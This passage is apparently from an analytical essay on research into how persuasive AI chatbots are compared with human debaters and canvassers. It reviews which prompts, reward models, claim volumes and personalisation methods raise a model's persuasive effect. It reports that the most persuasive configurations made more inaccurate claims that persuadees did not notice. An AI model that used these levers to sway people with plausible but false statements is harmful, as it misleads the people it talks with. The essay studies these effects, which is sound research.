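The table gives each group's effect on opinions compared with the control conversation, then how much more the AI changed opinions. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Human persuaders | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead, Studies 1 to 3 pooled (pp) | AI's lead within the same study (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | – |
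| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | – |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | – |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.4) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | – | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

Every human group changed people's minds. Even the random laypeople, with no training and little incentive, moved people nearly five points in 15 minutes. The AI moved people about 13 points (its lead over any group in the table plus that group's own effect), and the intervals for its lead are all well above zero.

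The elite debaters have two figures because they were compared with the AI in two ways. The 4.6 comes from comparing them with AI conversations pooled from Studies 1 to 3, some of which took place months later. The 6.0 comes from a model that estimates the AI's effect separately for each study, and it compares the debaters only with the AI conversations in Study 1. The 6.0 is the better measure of how the debaters fared against the AI, because the persuadees on both sides came from the same pool at the same time and were assigned at random. The AI seems to have done somewhat better in Study 1 than on average across the three studies.

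The difference matters most for judging the coaching. The only figure for the coached debaters, 4.1, comes from a comparison within one study, as does 6.0, so the like-for-like change is from 6.0 to 4.1. Comparing 4.1 with 4.6 instead would suggest that coaching had almost no effect.

### Coaching the debaters

The coaching arm of Study 2 tested whether people who had been less persuasive than the AI could catch up by studying it. Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs stronger than themselves, and if persuaders could do the same, the AI's lead might be temporary.

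Forty-three of the 56 debaters came back and spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them chat with the AI, read its instructions, and reread their own conversations from Study 1. Each conversation was marked with how much it had changed the other person's view, and at any point in it the debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place. They then argued the same issues again for the same rewards.

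The debaters' messages grew by about ten words, or 19%, and they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the data are compatible with no improvement. That gain is about half of the 1.9 points by which the gap narrowed. The rest presumably comes from other differences between the two studies, such as the 13 debaters who did not return.

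Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that training humans does not appear to close the gap. That fairly describes this experiment, but eight hours is very little training for people who had competed for nine years on average. The coached debaters had the best result of any human group, and a year of this kind of practice might have achieved more. But the humans may be limited mostly by how much they can write and how fast. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

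### Could any individual beat it?

Because a group's average can hide a few very persuasive people, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in Studies 1 and 2. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because coached debaters counted once before coaching and once after. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, from a coached debater, compared with the AI's average of 13.9 points in those two studies.

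Each persuader held only about 8 to 25 conversations, so some would look excellent or hopeless by luck. The researchers allowed for this with a standard method that pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, and pulls harder when there is less data. Because this could have hidden an exceptional persuader, they also ran the analysis without it. This time, 3 of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a statistically significant margin. If all 318 people had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16 such results, so three is no evidence that anybody was better.

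They also estimated that a new persuader from any of these groups would have less than a one in a thousand chance of beating the AI. This estimate assumes that talent follows a bell curve within each group, and bell curves are least reliable at the extremes, where an exceptional persuader would be. The finding that none of these 275 people beat the AI is more secure.

The AI was also ahead on all ten policy issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of persuadees examined, including groups defined by age, politics and personality. Its lead was largest among people who began by disagreeing. For someone a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions, the lead was 8.7 points, compared with 3.7 for someone three quarters of the way up. Part of this difference arises because a person who starts at 85 out of 100 cannot move up by much.

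All of these figures describe opinions straight after the conversation. When the researchers asked again months later, most of the change had gone.

### Why the two pictures differ

The meta-analysis found no difference in persuasiveness between models and people, but a year later the AI beat world champions. The choice of human opponents cannot explain this change, because the 2026 experiments used much stronger human persuaders than most earlier ones, which should have made the AI's lead smaller. Against random laypeople, the group most like the humans in the earlier studies, the AI led by 8.2 points.

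The format probably explains a good part of it. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the meta-analysis used a single written message, and the five with GPT-3 models all used messages of under 200 words. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of design in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. They asked GPT-4 to write messages in the voice of an American political party and compared them with messages by human persuasion experts. A person writing one message has time to check the facts and cut the weak parts, so a model gains little from being fast. In a live chat, the person has a minute or two to answer an objection they may never have heard before, while the model can answer at once and at length.

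Conversation is not the whole explanation, though. The meta-analysis's three comparisons involving Claude models all used conversation, and on average they favoured AI no more than the other comparisons did.

The models had improved. The newest in the meta-analysis was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, while the 2026 experiments included models released up to a year later. Instructions may also have mattered. The 2026 team told its models to use the strategy that had worked best in earlier research, but the meta-analysis did not record what instructions earlier researchers gave theirs. Without instructions on how to persuade, a model may default to the polite, balanced style that its post-training encourages.

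All of these things changed at once, so these studies can't show how much each contributed. An experiment that put GPT-3 and GPT-5.4 into the same conversations with the same instructions would isolate the effect of the model. The meta-analysis does show that the ability was not present in every model and every setting. If it came simply from reading a lot of persuasive text, GPT-3 should already have had much of it.

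### Which people, and what kind of persuasion

Premise 2 is true in its stronger form for text conversations with strangers about public policy. How far it holds in other settings depends on who the experiments left out and what the format prevented people from doing.

The main claim has become narrower. The June 2026 version of the paper ended by describing the AI as more persuasive than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit", a line quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 462*. A later revision refers only to the expert humans tested, and acknowledges that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Debaters train to impress judges who follow every point, which is different from persuading a stranger who has never thought about the issue. However, the results in the table suggest that professional experience made surprisingly little difference,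 since the canvassers, who had held thousands of conversations, did about as well as the members of the public who had qualified through the online tournament.

One reason may be that canvassers do most of their persuading aloud. They can hear hesitation and respond to it, and people find it harder to walk away from someone on their doorstep than to close a chat window. Canvassers lost these advantages when they had to type, while the AI was working in the medium it learned from. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better face to face, but cite evidence suggesting the gain would be small. In large studies, political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. We can't tell from either result how a good canvasser compares with a model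 when both can speak.

The chat software may have added to the humans' difficulties. It blocked copying and pasting so that they couldn't use AI-written replies. It also kept persuaders from typing until the other person had answered. Blocking pasting was necessary for a clean comparison, but it made the humans slower than real campaigners, who would paste in answers from a prepared file.

The persuaders and persuadees were also strangers. Much of the persuasion that matters happens between people who know each other, such as a doctor and a patient or two friends. A friend already has trust that an AI would have to earn, and the quiz experiment suggests that an AI can lose trust quickly once people catch it being wrong. Persuadees in the policy conversations had much less chance to catch errors, because the questions had no answer key.

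The persuadees had agreed to take part and were paid about £12 an hour to stay and talk. People who join online surveys are used to reading text on a screen and giving opinions about it, and many of these participants took part several times. Practice at being persuaded does not explain the AI's lead, which held in people's first sessions. But an experiment with willing participants cannot measure how persuasive a chatbot would be to voters who ignore a campaign's messages and will not spend 14 minutes talking to it.

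The people being persuaded also did not know whether they were talking to an AI, and the researchers did not ask them, because the question could have affected later conversations. Some must have guessed, given how quickly nearly 300 words appeared. In other research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, but participants in that research read messages instead of having conversations. Someone who finds out halfway through a conversation that their sympathetic partner is a program might react differently.

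Finally, each persuader spoke to the persuadee without an opponent, and the researchers compared how much each had swayed people. In an election campaign or a trial, the same audience hears both sides, and each side can point out what the other has left out. The Llama debates are closer to that situation, and a model won only about half of the verdicts there, though it was an older one.

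## Does the skill come from knowing rhetoric?

Premise 3 is that models persuade well because they learned from text how people persuade one another. The AI's lead over debaters and canvassers fits that premise, but it also fits other explanations. Suppose a chatbot changes Anna's mind about shelter funding. It may have known how to handle a reluctant listener, which is knowledge of rhetoric. But it may also have known the council's budget, or written two thousand words while a canvasser typed three hundred, or its developers may have trained it on records of which conversations changed people's minds.

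*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on these sources. Its three experiments collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Nineteen models argued for 707 political positions in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions and, in two of the experiments, whether it had extra help aimed at persuasion. They measured changes of opinion much as in the 2026 experiments, against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also extracted and checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations.

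### Eight instructions

In each conversation the model received one of eight instructions, most based on research into human persuasion. The table shows how each compared with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

| Instruction | What the model had to do | Effect relative to the basic instruction (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many high-quality facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
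| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | At most +1.37 |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree | At most +1.37 |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | At most +1.37 |
| Mega | Read descriptions of all the strategies and use any or none | At most +1.37 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's own moral values | Worse |
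| Deep canvassing | Draw out and listen to the person's views before arguing | Worse |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – |

The information instruction raised the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, the 27% gain from prompting reported in the paper's abstract. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which a handbook of persuasion might recommend, made models less persuasive than using no strategy.

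Rhetorical technique could still matter. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the results only show that these strategies work less well when a language model uses them. Deep canvassing depends on the listener feeling heard, and people may not believe a program has empathy. But evidence from human persuaders doesn't offer much support for the psychological strategies either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, and that these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by information.

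Models given the "mega" prompt, which listed all the strategies, could have chosen to rely on facts, and would then have done about as well as models given the information instruction. They did at least 0.9 points worse. Models may be able to carry out the best strategy but unable to identify it as the best, or the long list of options may have led them to mix techniques. Either way, the researchers found out which instruction worked by testing it on thousands of people, and the models that beat the debaters in 2026 had this instruction in their prompts.

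### Counting claims

To explain why information worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in one conversation, such as "We turned people away on forty nights." Value judgments such as "nobody should have to sleep outside" don't count. GPT-4o did the counting, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated strongly with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

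Instructions that produced more claims also changed opinions more. The correlation was 0.77, but the interval is wide (0.09 to 0.99) because there were few instructions to compare. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information instruction and fewer than 10 under the others. Across all conditions in the three experiments, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among commercial models.

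The fit was even closer in the 2026 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues took 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, and plotted each group's average effect against the logarithm of its average number of claims, a scale on which going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 20. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, and a straight line accounted for 89% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.89). A straight line fitted about equally well among humans alone and among AI systems alone.

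The objection is that the number of claims was not randomly assigned. In the levers study, the researchers randomised the instructions and counted the claims afterwards. We can therefore be confident that the information instruction increased persuasion, but it may also have made replies longer, clearer or better organised, and any of these could have caused the increase. Length is the most obvious alternative explanation, because longer messages contain more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the numbers of words and claims in the same model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. This is useful evidence but doesn't rule out something else that varies with both.

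The R² of 0.89 is also less impressive than it sounds. It describes 13 averages, not thousands of individual conversations, and anything that increased steadily from laypeople to debaters to AI, as fluency might, would produce a similar line.

The researchers also don't know why additional claims would help. Each claim might add a little weight, as it would for someone weighing the evidence fairly. A longer list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Under the definitions used earlier, this last possibility is closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion, even if every claim is true.

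### The AI at a debater's pace

The 2026 team also tested volume by experiment. In Study 2, they added a version of the AI that had to write about as much as the elite debaters had written in Study 1, and about as fast. Software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because models only loosely obeyed instructions to write a given number of words. The team therefore adjusted the target for each model every day, using the formula

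ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, p is the share of the data already collected, and ℓ is the new target. Suppose the debaters averaged 50 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of the data. Its new target would be (50 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 40 words, which would bring its final average to 50.

| Persuader in Study 2 | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Turns | Lead over coached debaters (pp) |
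|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | Under 1 | 6.5 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| AI at human pace | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | – |

Slowing the AI down removed its lead over the coached debaters and cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Persuadees' ratings suggest that the loss of information mattered most. Their scores for the strength of the arguments and for how much they had learned both fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, while their scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much. The slower AI also seemed more human to them.

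This is the best evidence that the AI's lead came from throughput, the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time. But the restriction made the AI write less, reply later and make fewer claims, so we can't tell which of these changes caused the four-point drop. Writing to a tight word limit may also have made its arguments worse in ways unrelated to the number of facts.

The levers study compared single messages with conversations, which gives some idea of how much volume matters without a human opponent. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. A model can write more in a conversation, but it can also answer objections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of volume. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the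 effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

The number of claims cannot fully explain persuasion, even within Study 2. Coaching raised the debaters' claims from about three per conversation to about four and a half. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. With the slowed AI included, humans were also 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. The debaters may have used each fact more effectively, or the AI's later facts may have added little.

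### More claims, fewer of them true

A search-enabled version of GPT-4o scored the accuracy of every claim in the levers study from 0 to 100. Its scores agreed well with the fact-checkers' (a correlation of 0.84), and 81% of claims scored above 50, which Hackenburg and colleagues counted as accurate. However, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

- The information instruction reduced the accurate share of GPT-4o's claims (March 2025 version) from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
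- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.
- Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness, a method described below, added 2.3 points of persuasion in open models and cost 2.2 points of accuracy.

The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, given the model, instructions and training. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They moved people who had disagreed at the start by 26.1 points. The AI made about 22 claims in each conversation, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

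The evidence doesn't show that lying makes a model more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. It made more false claims than under the ordinary information instruction and was 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, false claims had no extra effect once the total number of claims was taken into account. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material. If so, someone who asks for twenty-five reasons to fund a shelter should check the later ones, though the first five will probably be good.

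False claims didn't seem to hurt persuasion either. In the 2026 experiments, accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well than all claims together (an R² of 0.75 against 0.89), although a difference of that size across 13 averages isn't strong evidence by itself. More worryingly, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether persuadees thought their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). People who heard false claims also felt they had learned as much as those who didn't. But in the quiz described earlier, where people could discover wrong answers, they grew warier of an AI that had misled them.

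Much of the persuasion in these experiments therefore seems to come from the impression of being informed. This is awkward for premise 3, because inventing a plausible statistic requires no knowledge of the subject and little knowledge of the listener.

### What size adds

If skill came mainly from absorbing text, larger models might be expected to be much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 17 models, measuring size by the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining. The largest model used more than 10,000 times as many as the smallest. For the open models, this number was six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. To limit the effect of differences in later training, they trained most of the open models on the same 100,000 example conversations.

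Among the models with identical conversation training, ten times more computation was associated with 1.8 more points of persuasion (1.4 to 2.2). Across all 17 models the figure was 1.6. Commercial models, which were all post-trained differently, showed no reliable trend (0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9). The March 2025 GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, though both are thought to be considerably larger. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, published in *PNAS* in 2025, reported diminishing returns to model size for single written messages. The levers results suggest that size may matter more in conversation.

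A larger model knows more facts, writes better and follows instructions more reliably, so we can't tell from this trend which kind of knowledge helps. The trend also doesn't show that reading more text helps, because the three smallest models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, all trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, although the largest of the three used eight times as much computation as the smallest.

The size results can be compared with the effect of post-training. On the fitted line, a model with 100 times the computation of the leading models of 2025 would be about 3.2 points more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o, which are probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the company changed only the post-training between them, and it hasn't said that it was trying to make the model persuasive.

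### Training on what worked

The levers study also tested two forms of training aimed directly at persuasion. In one, the researchers picked about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment and trained two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate them. This raised persuasion by 0.26 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, but it made the models' claims more accurate.

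The other form used a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. This was a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations with known results. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the open models' average of 7.3. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the small Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That gain of roughly half is probably the source of the "51%" for post-training in the abstract. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on a base of 9.8, perhaps because their candidate replies resembled one another and left less to choose from.

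| Change | Gain in persuasion (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in pretraining, all models | 1.6 |
| Information instruction instead of the basic one | 2.3 |
| Imitating successful conversations, open models | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

The reward model only chose among replies that the small Llama could already write, so the Llama must have been capable of three more points of persuasion than it normally achieved. It lacked information about which replies worked. Pretraining gives models little of this information, so the researchers had to get it from tens of thousands of conversations with real people. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow its researchers to share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because anyone could use transcripts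 labeled with their results to train more persuasive models.

The reward model's 2.3-point gain also cannot come mainly from additional claims. In the open models it added 1.15 claims per conversation, which would be worth about 0.35 points at 0.30 points per claim. The 0.30 comes from comparing instructions, so it may not transfer exactly, but it would have to be nearly seven times too low for the added claims to explain the whole gain. The reward model must have been picking better arguments, or better ways of putting them. Persuasion and claim density did rise together, as Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise, but claim density rose too little to account for most of the gain.

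A smaller study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers took a small Llama model modified to refuse fewer requests and trained it in three stages. They first trained it to imitate conspiracy websites, which also stopped it from refusing instructions to be persuasive. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues that were either neutral or written by GPT-4 or by the model at one of its three stages.

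Imitating persuasive arguments increased the model's effect by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage, and training on pairs added only 0.03. In the levers study, by contrast, imitation failed and records of what worked helped. But Dalmiere and colleagues compared imitation with a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, not with an ordinary chatbot, so imitation may only have repaired some of the damage from that earlier training. In their experiment, GPT-4's texts also had no more effect than neutral ones, although single messages in the levers study moved people by six or seven points, so the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect modest gains. The levers study is better evidence on this question because it used ordinary models as the baseline and many more people.

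### Persuasion nobody asked for

To learn how models behave by default, rather than under instruction, Poungpeth and colleagues simulated 6,000 conversations in which five models answered questions from Reddit forums about politics, marketing, mental health and general knowledge. They asked some models to be persuasive and gave others almost no instructions. They used another model to label the techniques in each reply, and compared the replies with the highest-rated human comments on the same posts.

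All but three of the 7,657 labelled replies from models contained at least one technique, and together they used 35 of the 40 techniques on the list. Models evidently know a wide range of rhetoric, and they adjust it to the subject. For example, encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health but 20% of replies overall. Their most common technique by far was the logical appeal, which appeared in 69% of replies and 23% of human comments. People more often tried to frighten or upset the reader or cited the experience of ordinary people, and only people used threats.

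If models simply reproduced the persuasion they had read, their replies should look more like the forum comments. The difference suggests that post-training gives models an informative, reasoned style, close to the one that worked best in the levers study. This is tentative, because Poungpeth and colleagues did not compare models before and after post-training, and a long reply has more room for techniques than a forum comment. The researchers also counted techniques without measuring whether anyone changed their mind.

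### How much of this is rhetoric?

The simplest explanation is that AI persuades better than experts by delivering facts quickly, without any special insight into people. Telling the AI to provide facts worked better than telling it to use any psychological technique, and persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Most importantly, the AI lost its lead when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. I think this explanation of the lead is mostly right, but it doesn't account for all of the AI's persuasive skill.

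An AI restricted to writing 55-word messages at a typist's speed still matched the best human group in the experiments. Those debaters had known the issues for about six weeks, had done about 16 hours of paid research and had practised against the AI. Speed explains why the unrestricted AI outperformed them, but not why the slow one did as well as they did. Part of the reason is that the slow AI made more than twice as many claims, which takes knowledge of the subject and the ability to state facts briefly in a way a stranger can follow.

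Choosing facts is also a rhetorical skill. Anna's council may publish two hundred figures about housing, and a persuader has to guess which three will matter to someone who worries about tax. Teachers of rhetoric since antiquity have treated finding the right material as part of their subject. The reward model's results suggest that this kind of choice matters, since picking among replies from the same model increased persuasion by far more than the extra claims can explain.

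Still, these findings weaken premise 3. In Hinton's account, models persuade because they have learned from text how people work. The evidence shows instead that models persuade largely with facts, or with statements that look like facts, and that people had to tell them to do so. They improved further when researchers gave them records of what had changed people's minds. Pretraining probably provides the facts, the fluency and a large stock of techniques, but much less knowledge of which technique to use, which is what models were supposed to learn from Machiavelli.

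The results behind "facts delivered fast" concern political opinions, but information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action.

### Separating the sources

An experiment could test whether the number of claims matters by assigning it at random. Researchers would give every persuader, human or AI, the same sheet of forty checked facts about shelter funding and allow no others. Software would set how many facts each conversation included, say five, ten or twenty, and restatement and polite conversation would fill the remaining space to keep the word count constant. If twenty facts persuaded people more than five at the same length, the number of claims would matter independently of length. If they didn't, the persuasive effect probably came from length. Varying the delay before each reply separately would show whether speed adds anything beyond volume.

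Researchers could use the same sheet to measure skill at choosing facts. Software would pick the facts at random in some conversations, the model would pick them in others, and a reward model would pick them in the rest. If the model's choices persuaded people more than random ones, with the same number of facts and words, that would be evidence of rhetorical knowledge rather than an effect of volume. The sample would have to be large but not impractical. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference would require about 1,570 conversations per group, and the levers study was many times larger.

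Testing whether the skill comes from training on text about people is harder, because it means changing the training data. Researchers would train two models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text without debates, sermons, sales letters and handbooks of persuasion. Both would then get the same post-training and the same fact sheet. The models needn't be huge, since a Llama model with 8 billion parameters shifted people's views by about 6 points and was trained with roughly one six-hundredth of the computation estimated for Grok-3. Filtering the text would be difficult because people also try to persuade one another in novels, product reviews and emails about meetings, so removing all persuasion would leave very little to train on. A partial filter would still be informative if the filtered model, given the same facts, were clearly worse at changing minds.

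## Do the models understand the person they are persuading?

A model's training text shows people of different ages, jobs and politics responding differently to the same appeal. Knowledge of these differences is the social part of textual social knowledge. If this knowledge helps a model persuade, the model should persuade Anna better once it knows something about her, and when it knows nothing about her, it should try to find out more.

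Personalisation means fitting an argument to information about the person being persuaded. In most experiments, researchers collect this information in a survey and give it to the persuader. Planning theory of mind is a more demanding skill. It means finding out what another person knows and wants, and using that to plan what to say to change their choice. A fundraiser for a shelter who receives a card saying that Anna is 70 and retired can personalise a letter to her. The fundraiser needs planning theory of mind to phone Anna instead, learn by asking that she distrusts the council, and therefore begin the appeal by saying that the shelter is independent of it.

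### Six facts about an opponent

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation in live debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans through Prolific and randomly varied whether each participant debated another participant or GPT-4, and whether the opponent saw personal data about them. They also varied the topic, drawing it from one of three groups based on how strong people's opinions on it usually were. Whether the penny should stay in circulation was a weak-opinion topic, and whether colleges should consider race in admissions was a strong-opinion one. This 2 × 2 × 3 design gave 12 conditions with 50 debates in each.

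The personal data were gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, all from a short survey before the debate. GPT-4 was instructed to use this information to choose arguments more likely to convince its opponent.

Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5. The software then assigned them a side to argue regardless of their own view, and they debated for ten minutes, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Afterwards they rated the proposition again. Salvi and colleagues counted a move towards the opponent's side as persuasion, and used participants who had debated a human with no personal information about them as the baseline.

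GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who didn't have the data (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the data, it raised them by 21.9%, but the interval (−16.2% to 77.3%) includes zero, so the experiment did not show a clear difference from a human opponent. Humans who saw the data did slightly worse than humans who didn't, by 15.7%, which could also be chance. They had only a few minutes to work out how to use it.

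The paper's abstract also states its main result, the 81.2% increase in odds, in another form. GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, in pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. Suppose, with invented numbers and a simple yes-or-no outcome, that 20 of every 100 people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent, so the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.453, so about 31 of every 100 people who debate GPT-4 would end up agreeing with it (0.453/1.453).

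If we pick one person at random from each group, only the person who debated GPT-4 agrees with their opponent in about 25% of pairs (0.31 × 0.80), and only the person who debated a human does in about 14% (0.20 × 0.69). In the other 61%, both agree or neither does. Excluding these ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 25 of every 39 pairs, or 64%. The odds ratio gives the same result (1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644).

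The 64.4% should be compared with 50%, the score on this measure if the opponents were equally persuasive. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 was 64% more persuasive. Scimex's press summary, *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, says GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time in online debates, without mentioning ties. In the invented example, GPT-4 was more persuasive in only 25% of all pairs, including ties.

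On the rating scale itself, GPT-4 with the data outperformed human opponents by 0.36 of a point (0.12 to 0.60), or 9% of the 1-to-5 range. Much of this advantage came from people moving away from their human opponents' positions. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version covering the first 820 participants, reported that people who debated humans moved 0.22 of a point away from their opponent on average. They had just spent several minutes arguing for their own side, and may have persuaded themselves. People who debated GPT-4 with the data moved 0.14 of a point towards it.

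### What the data added

None of these comparisons isolates personalisation, because GPT-4 with the data differs from a human without it in both the persuader and the information available. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data does isolate it. The 2025 article reported a significant difference in that comparison (P = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 with the data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it.

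That conclusion no longer stands, because Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error in *Author Correction* in September 2026. They now estimate that the data raised the odds by 48.7% (interval −2.9% to 127.6%, P = 0.07), and write that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage from personalisation. One version of GPT-4 clearly did better than the human baseline and the other didn't, but that doesn't show that the two versions differed from each other. The estimate still favours personalisation, but with 150 debates per group the experiment was too small to settle the matter.

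The transcripts don't show whether GPT-4 understood the people it was persuading. Its writing had much the same tone, pronouns and reading difficulty whether or not it had their personal data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the difference lay in which issues it raised. If GPT-4 knew that someone was 70 and retired, for example, it might discuss council tax on a fixed income and leave out jobs. If so, it was using what it had learned from text about groups such as retired people, which would be social knowledge, though of a rather stereotyped kind.

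Earlier research on single messages had mixed results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT tailored to the reader's psychological profile influenced readers more than generic ones, in a series of small studies with 1,788 people in total. The 2024 paper by Salvi and colleagues also cites an experiment in which demographic and political data did not make GPT-4's messages detectably more persuasive, and another in which political adverts tailored to personality were slightly more persuasive.

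In the levers study, which was large enough to measure a small effect, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring persuasion to the individual. One added the participant's initial rating of the issue and written reasons for it to the model's prompt. Another trained models on conversations accompanied by this information and nine demographic and political details. The third gave all of this information to a reward model. Pooled, these methods added 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Based on the study's estimate for factual claims, one or two more claims would add about as much.

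This is surprising, because the models had each person's own explanation of their views, which is much better information than Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4.

### Why knowing the listener adds so little

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a 0.43-point benefit from personalisation in the levers study. If ratings there had a standard deviation of about 20 points, that would be 0.02 standard deviations. Multiplying by 1.81, a common rule of thumb for estimating the logarithm of an odds ratio, gives a result equivalent to an increase of about 4% in the odds. Salvi and colleagues' corrected interval for the benefit of personal data runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, so their experiment is compatible with both this small benefit and a large one.

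Another possibility is that the benefit really was larger in the debates. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than its human opponents and had to choose its points carefully. Models in the levers study could make many more points, and might make the one that matters to Anna by chance. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A test would give the same model the same personal data under a tight word limit and a loose one.

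A model in the levers study could also learn about its persuadee during the conversation. If the persuadee typed that shelters attract crime, the model could answer that objection even without survey data about it. The experiment therefore measured the value of having information in advance, and the model's ability to adapt during the conversation may account for part of the 8.5 points.

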